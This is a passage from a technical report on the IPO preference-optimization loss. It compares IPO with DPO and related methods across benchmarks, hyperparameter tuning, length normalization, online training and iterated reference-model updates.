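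On the Anthropic dialogues, with Gemma 2 2B, this gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than TR-DPO, which periodically updates the reference model. The comparison covers variants of DPO, not IPO, but it suggests that both the shape of the loss and how regularization is spread over the pairs matter.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat over-optimization as a problem that IPO shares with DPO and trace it to the mismatch between the squared penalty and the KL divergence. They prefer this explanation to missing data partly because *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* found that neither coverage nor data quality convincingly explains why performance declines more with training on fixed pairs than with training on newly generated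 text.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with four outputs, the best of which has a probability of 0.1 under the reference model. The optimal model raises this to only 0.18 at β = 1, but chooses the best output almost every time at β = 0.05. At β = 1 the squared penalty pulls in nearly the same direction as a KL penalty. As β falls toward 0.05, the two directions quickly diverge and can even become opposite.

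Their remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by

w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)]·[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

with an upper limit on w to keep a few pairs from dominating. The weight makes an average over the fixed data stand in for an average over the trained model's own outputs, without generating any text. Nguyen and colleagues report that it reduces over-optimization, especially when regularization is weak, and that it outperforms other methods designed for the purpose.

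If each output in a pair has lost 5 nats of log-probability, the weight w is e^(−10), or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further influence on training. IPO would still train on that pair at full strength, because the margin between the two outputs is still zero.

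## Benchmark results, implementation details and online training

In recent benchmark comparisons, IPO's results range from matching the best methods to ranking next to last. Much of this variation probably comes from how each team chose τ.

### IPO at its default setting

In the newest comparison, from 2026, Xu and colleagues trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with eight preference methods. They ran each method with five random seeds and default hyperparameters, which for IPO were τ = 0.1 and a target of 5 nats. They tested the models on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, and measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the preferred answer the higher log-probability. The pairs came from mathematics solutions that the models had written themselves and from the general answers in UltraFeedback.

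| Test | Model | IPO | DPO | SimPO | TPO-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 64.2 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| IFEval | Qwen3.5 9B | 59.7 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| IFEval | Ministral 3 8B | 70.3 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| Accuracy, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 43.8 | 47.0 | 72.4 | 71.4 |
| Accuracy, mathematics | Qwen3.5 9B | 55.4 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 68.0 |
| Accuracy, mathematics | Ministral 3 8B | 50.8 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
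| Accuracy, UltraFeedback | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 43.4 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Qwen3.5 9B | 42.8 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 53.4 |
| Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Ministral 3 8B | 45.2 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 51.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 63.1, 59.8 and 70.3 on IFEval, and IPO improved on this baseline for only one of the three models. IPO trailed DPO by 0.9 to 1.6 points, which is two to three standard errors on each model. In preference accuracy, IPO ranked seventh of eight methods in all six tests. Only ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss, did worse.

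Preference accuracy is poorly suited to evaluating a loss with a 5-nat target. Shifting every pair by 5 nats would correct few of a reference model's wrong rankings (see the section on residual probability). A method with a small target should therefore score close to its reference model, however good or bad its generated answers are.

Each accuracy score also has a sampling error of about 5 points, because the held-out mathematics set had only 100 problems. Repeating the training with five seeds doesn't reduce this error. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 200,000 conversations before running the preference methods, most of the differences between the methods disappeared. IPO and DPO both scored 49% with the DeepSeek model. With Ministral, IPO scored 47%, DPO 48% and SimPO 51.2%.

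A finite target doesn't by itself explain IPO's low scores. TPO-H, the variant with a Huber loss, also has a finite target, and it beat DPO in eight of the nine tests. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen reference model, which TPO-H and SimPO don't use. But the methods also differ in the size of their targets and in how they treat length, and no run in the comparison changes only one of these three things.

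### The same loss after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method before comparing them. They started every run from a supervised fine-tuned model and searched over learning rates and regularization strengths together. For IPO on the Llama and Mistral models, they tried strengths from 0.0007 to 0.1, which correspond to target margins from 714 nats down to 5. The study took about 651 GPU-days.

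The next table gives the best settings. It includes 2/β for DPO because, near a margin of zero, DPO's loss resembles a squared loss with its minimum at a margin of 2/β.

| Task and model | Best τ, IPO | IPO target (nats) | Best β, DPO | 2/β (nats) | IPO score | DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.005 | 100 | 0.05 | 40 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.001 | 500 | 0.01 | 200 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
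| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 500 | 0.003 | 667 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.005 | 100 | 0.05 | 40 | 32.3 | 32.8 |

The scores are win rates against the dataset's summaries, length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and average success rates on six sets of mathematics problems. IPO and DPO have similar scores in every row. IPO's lead of 1.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either score, though it doesn't depend on one lucky run. IPO's three best configurations averaged 27.1, compared with 26.2 for DPO. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-corrected score of the eight methods, again at τ = 0.001.

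The default of 0.1 was not the best setting in any of these experiments. The best targets were 2 to 100 times as large as the 5 nats that Xu and colleagues used. They were also within a factor of 2.5 of DPO's 2/β in every case, including Mistral, where the target was 500 and 2/β was 400. After tuning, the two losses therefore affect the margin in nearly the same way at the start of training.

This success is weaker evidence for the finite target than it seems. With a target of 500 nats, the loss on a pair still has 80% of its initial slope when the margin reaches 100 nats. Unless margins grew far beyond that, IPO's loss pushed them up almost steadily throughout the run, and few pairs reached the target. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where a target of 10 nats worked best and IPO matched DPO with a target that training could plausibly reach.

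*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) tuned the regularization strength for each method, but only over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which give IPO targets of 50, 10 and 5 nats. Its own method beat IPO on Reddit summaries by 65 to 68 points, counting wins minus losses, and the paper concludes that IPO's uniform regularization is too rigid for the task. Gorbatovski and colleagues used summaries from the same source and found that IPO worked best with a target of 100 nats, which is outside that range, and that it then did as well as DPO.

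The two experiments used different models, and one trained small added matrices with LoRA while the other used much lower learning rates, so the best τ for one may not be the best for the other. But an untuned or narrowly tuned τ is still the most likely reason for a large part of IPO's deficit. A default of 0.1 also hurts IPO more than DPO, because DPO's margin can keep growing past any value. Repeating the IFEval comparison with τ between 0.001 and 0.01 would help test this explanation.

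#### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between two families of losses. Pairwise losses, such as IPO, DPO and SimPO, depend only on the difference between two scores. Pointwise losses push the preferred output's score up and the rejected output's score down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more than the four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2. None of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gives a larger difference in that direction.

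Their explanation is that a pointwise loss also trains the model to change the average score of all the answers to a prompt, which takes up capacity the model could use to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. In a toy experiment with very small networks, the gap was clearest at three hidden units. With one unit the results overlapped, and with more than four the networks learned the task under every loss.

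A pairwise loss does not constrain the average of the two log-ratios, which allows likelihood displacement. Cal-DPO, one of the pointwise methods, constrains it by adding separate squared targets of +1/(2β) and −1/(2β) for the two log-ratios, much as SPPO does. It scored 23.2 with Llama 3.1 8B, five points below IPO. The comparison is a little unfair to separate targets, because Cal-DPO's best β was 0.0003, which sets a target of a 1,667-nat increase in the preferred output's log-probability. Few outputs start out improbable enough for that to be possible, and the search on the Llama models included no target below 167 nats.

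### One target per answer or one per token

To interpret a value of τ, we also need to know how the implementation handles answer length. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that the original forms of IPO and DPO sum log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, while those of SimPO and ORPO divide the sum by the number of tokens. They note that averaging often makes training more stable, but that the result is no longer the logarithm of a probability.

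With summed log-probabilities, τ = 0.1 sets a target of 5 nats for the whole answer. If both answers have 200 tokens, that is 0.025 nats per token, or a change of about 2.5% in the odds at each step. With averaged log-probabilities, the same τ sets a target of 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats over the answer. This target is hard to reach. If the preferred answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −1 under the reference model, that average can rise by at most 1 nat, at which point the model is certain of every token. The rejected answer's log-probability must then fall by at least 4 nats per token, or 800 nats in total.

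| Target in nats, for 200-token answers | τ with sums | τ with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

Moving a setting from one implementation to the other therefore changes the target by a factor equal to the answer's length. A setting of 0.1 is very cautious with sums but aggressive with averages. The 500-nat target that worked best on UltraFeedback corresponds to an ordinary-looking setting of 0.2 with averages.

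Length also matters when one answer is longer than the other. Suppose the preferred answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 400, and training raises the log-probability of each token in the first by 0.01 nats and lowers that of each token in the second by 0.01. The summed margin is 4.5 nats, of which 4 come from the rejected answer because it is longer. A model can therefore meet a summed target mainly by making each token of a long rejected answer slightly less likely. Averaging gives the two answers equal weight, so each contributes half of the averaged margin of 0.02 nats.

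Averaging has a theoretical cost, though. The argument that single labels can stand in for win rates needs only a margin that splits into one part per output, so it survives. But that part is now the log-ratio divided by the length, and the optimum changes to

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = |y|·(p(y beats μ)/τ + c)

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same win rate no longer keep their relative odds. If one is eight times as long as the other, its log-ratio is eight times as large. This is no longer the reference model reweighted by win rate, and so no longer the solution of the objective from which Azar and colleagues derived IPO.

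### Labeling fresh samples during training

The report so far has covered offline training, which uses a dataset collected in advance. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) introduced an online version of IPO, in which the model being trained writes both answers. This version needs a preference model, a separate network trained on human comparisons to estimate p, the probability that a rater would choose the first answer over the second. Each training step has three parts.

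1. Sample two new answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Ask the preference model for p.
3. Apply IPO's loss to the pair in both orders, with weight p on the order in which the first answer wins and 1 − p on the other.

The gradient treats the sampled answers as fixed data and does not pass through the sampling. For the squared loss, the third step simplifies:

p·(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)·(h + 1/(2τ))² = (h − (2p − 1)/(2τ))² + a constant

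The target is now the optimal margin derived earlier for two outputs, which depends on how much raters agree. Offline IPO reaches this margin only when similar pairs with opposite labels balance each other. Here, each pair has its own estimate of disagreement, which is only as accurate as the preference model.

#### The equivalence with self-play

The optimum of offline IPO depends on μ, the distribution that produced the data. Online, the model takes the place of μ, so a model at which training comes to rest must satisfy

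π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y beats π)/τ)

with π on both sides. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that this is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two models. Each player's payoff is its chance of beating the other, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference model, plus τ times the opponent's. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own model alone.

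The paper also proves that the average gradient of online IPO matches that of self-play, in which a model improves its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. We can see why by expanding the loss:

1. Multiplied by τ, the loss on a pair is τh² − (2p − 1)h plus a constant.
2. Both answers come from the model, so the gradient of the average of τh² is proportional to the gradient of τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Tang and colleagues used the same fact about the squared penalty.
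3. The gradient of the average of (2p − 1)h is proportional, with the same factor, to the gradient of the model's chance of beating the frozen copy.

Together, the two terms push the model to increase the self-play objective, which is the win rate minus the KL penalty. Fresh samples also fix the weakness described earlier, that IPO's penalty can miss a growing KL divergence on outputs that aren't in the dataset. If the model starts to write something unusual, that text appears among the training pairs.

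DPO has no such equivalence. With two possible outputs, online DPO and online IPO have different stationary points unless raters are evenly split. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO.

#### When online sampling changes the answer

For two outputs, sampling online doesn't change IPO's optimum. Their win rates differ by p − 1/2 against any mixture of the two, so the optimal margin is always (2p − 1)/(2τ). With a third output, sampling online does matter, as in the earlier example where 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, everyone prefers B to C, and the reference model is uniform.

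| Training | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, uniform sampling, τ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Online, τ = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Online, τ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Offline, B comes first because it easily beats C. Online, the model soon generates C less often, so those wins count for less and A comes first because a majority prefers it to B. This correction depends on weak regularization. A leads only if C's probability falls below 20%, and at τ = 1 regularization toward the reference model keeps it above that, so B stays slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed μ gives the right winner for every set of preferences. Letting μ change with the model helps here but doesn't guarantee the right winner.

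#### Sampling from a mixture

The same paper proposes a compromise called IPO-MD, which samples both answers from a blend of the current model π and the reference model π_ref. The blend is proportional to π^(1−λ)·π_ref^λ, where λ is the mixing weight. At λ = 0 this is online IPO, and at λ = 1 the model is trained only to improve on the reference model. Sampling whole answers from the blend is infeasible, so the implementation mixes the two models' logits one token at a time, which gives a slightly different distribution.

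At IPO-MD's fixed point, the blend is the equilibrium of the same game with τ replaced by τ/(1 − λ). The paper's experiments used λ = 0.125 and 0.25, which raise τ by 14% and 33%. With changes this small, IPO-MD should behave much like online IPO.

### Results of online IPO

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* tested the methods on summarization. The researchers trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on 92,820 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The prompts for online training were news articles. For each contrastive method, the researchers tried the same five values of τ, from 0.1 to 10, and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000. They then trained each method at its best setting with three seeds and had PaLM 2 compare the summaries on 2,000 articles for every pair of seeds.

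| Opponent, trained online | Win rate of online IPO | Win rate of IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between seeds. The win rates of about 60% against DPO and SLiC are the clearest advantage for IPO in any comparison with tuned competitors discussed so far. PaLM 2 did not supply the training labels, so the gain can't come merely from exploiting the errors of the model that did.

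The lead over reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose every other method's checkpoint by how well it did against the reinforcement learning baseline. They had chosen the baseline itself by its score against the supervised model after 10,000 steps.

The comparison with Nash-MD-PG is more informative because Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient method for the same game and, at the same mixing weight, has the same fixed point as IPO-MD. The better summaries therefore can't come from a better objective. They may come from IPO's gradient, which uses both answers in a pair, while Nash-MD-PG updates the probability of only one. The paper gives a condition under which using both makes the gradient less noisy. The paper's own interpretation, that the IPO models are closer to a Nash equilibrium, is plausible, but beating four other methods doesn't measure the distance to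 an equilibrium.

The choice of τ also mattered in online training. At small values, IPO and DPO performed similarly, but as τ grew, IPO's win rate fell much faster, as expected from its stronger regularization at the same settings. With stronger regularization, training also took more steps to reach its best result. These results cover only one task and one small model, and the paper recommends tests on general conversation with much larger models.

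These results compare online methods only with each other. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* compared online with offline training using IPO's loss, and quality declined less when the model trained on newly generated text. Online IPO takes more compute, however, because it has to generate two answers for every comparison and run a second network to label them.

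### Repeated training with a new reference model

A way to keep training up to date with less compute is to work in rounds and replace the reference model with the trained model after each one. Xu and colleagues tried this with DPO on mathematics preference pairs, using the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and again measured preference accuracy.

| Reference model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never replaced | 50% |
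| Replaced every 2,000 steps | 68% |
| Replaced every 1,000 steps | 71% |
| Replaced every 500 steps | 71% |
| Replaced every 200 steps | 73% |
| None (SimPO) | 75% |

They explain the improvement by saturation, since a new reference model sets every margin back to zero and restores DPO's slope.

They did not run the experiment with IPO, but the consequences for its target follow from the loss. Each replacement also resets IPO's margins to zero, and the next round then aims for another 1/(2τ) on top of what the model has already learned. For two outputs, if each round runs to its optimum, the total margin relative to the first reference model after n rounds is

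n·(2p − 1)/(2τ)

When the reference model is updated each round, the target limits how far the model moves in one round but not how far it moves overall. Online IPO with a fixed reference model doesn't have this problem, because it always measures margins from the same starting point.

Repetition would help with pairs on which the reference model strongly favors the wrong answer. At τ = 0.1, ten rounds of unanimous labels add 50 nats to the correct answer's log-odds, enough to reverse a bias of 47. But repetition also shifts pairs on which raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, ten rounds add 10 nats in its favor, multiplying its odds by about 22,000. For two outputs, ten rounds at τ = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at τ = 0.01.
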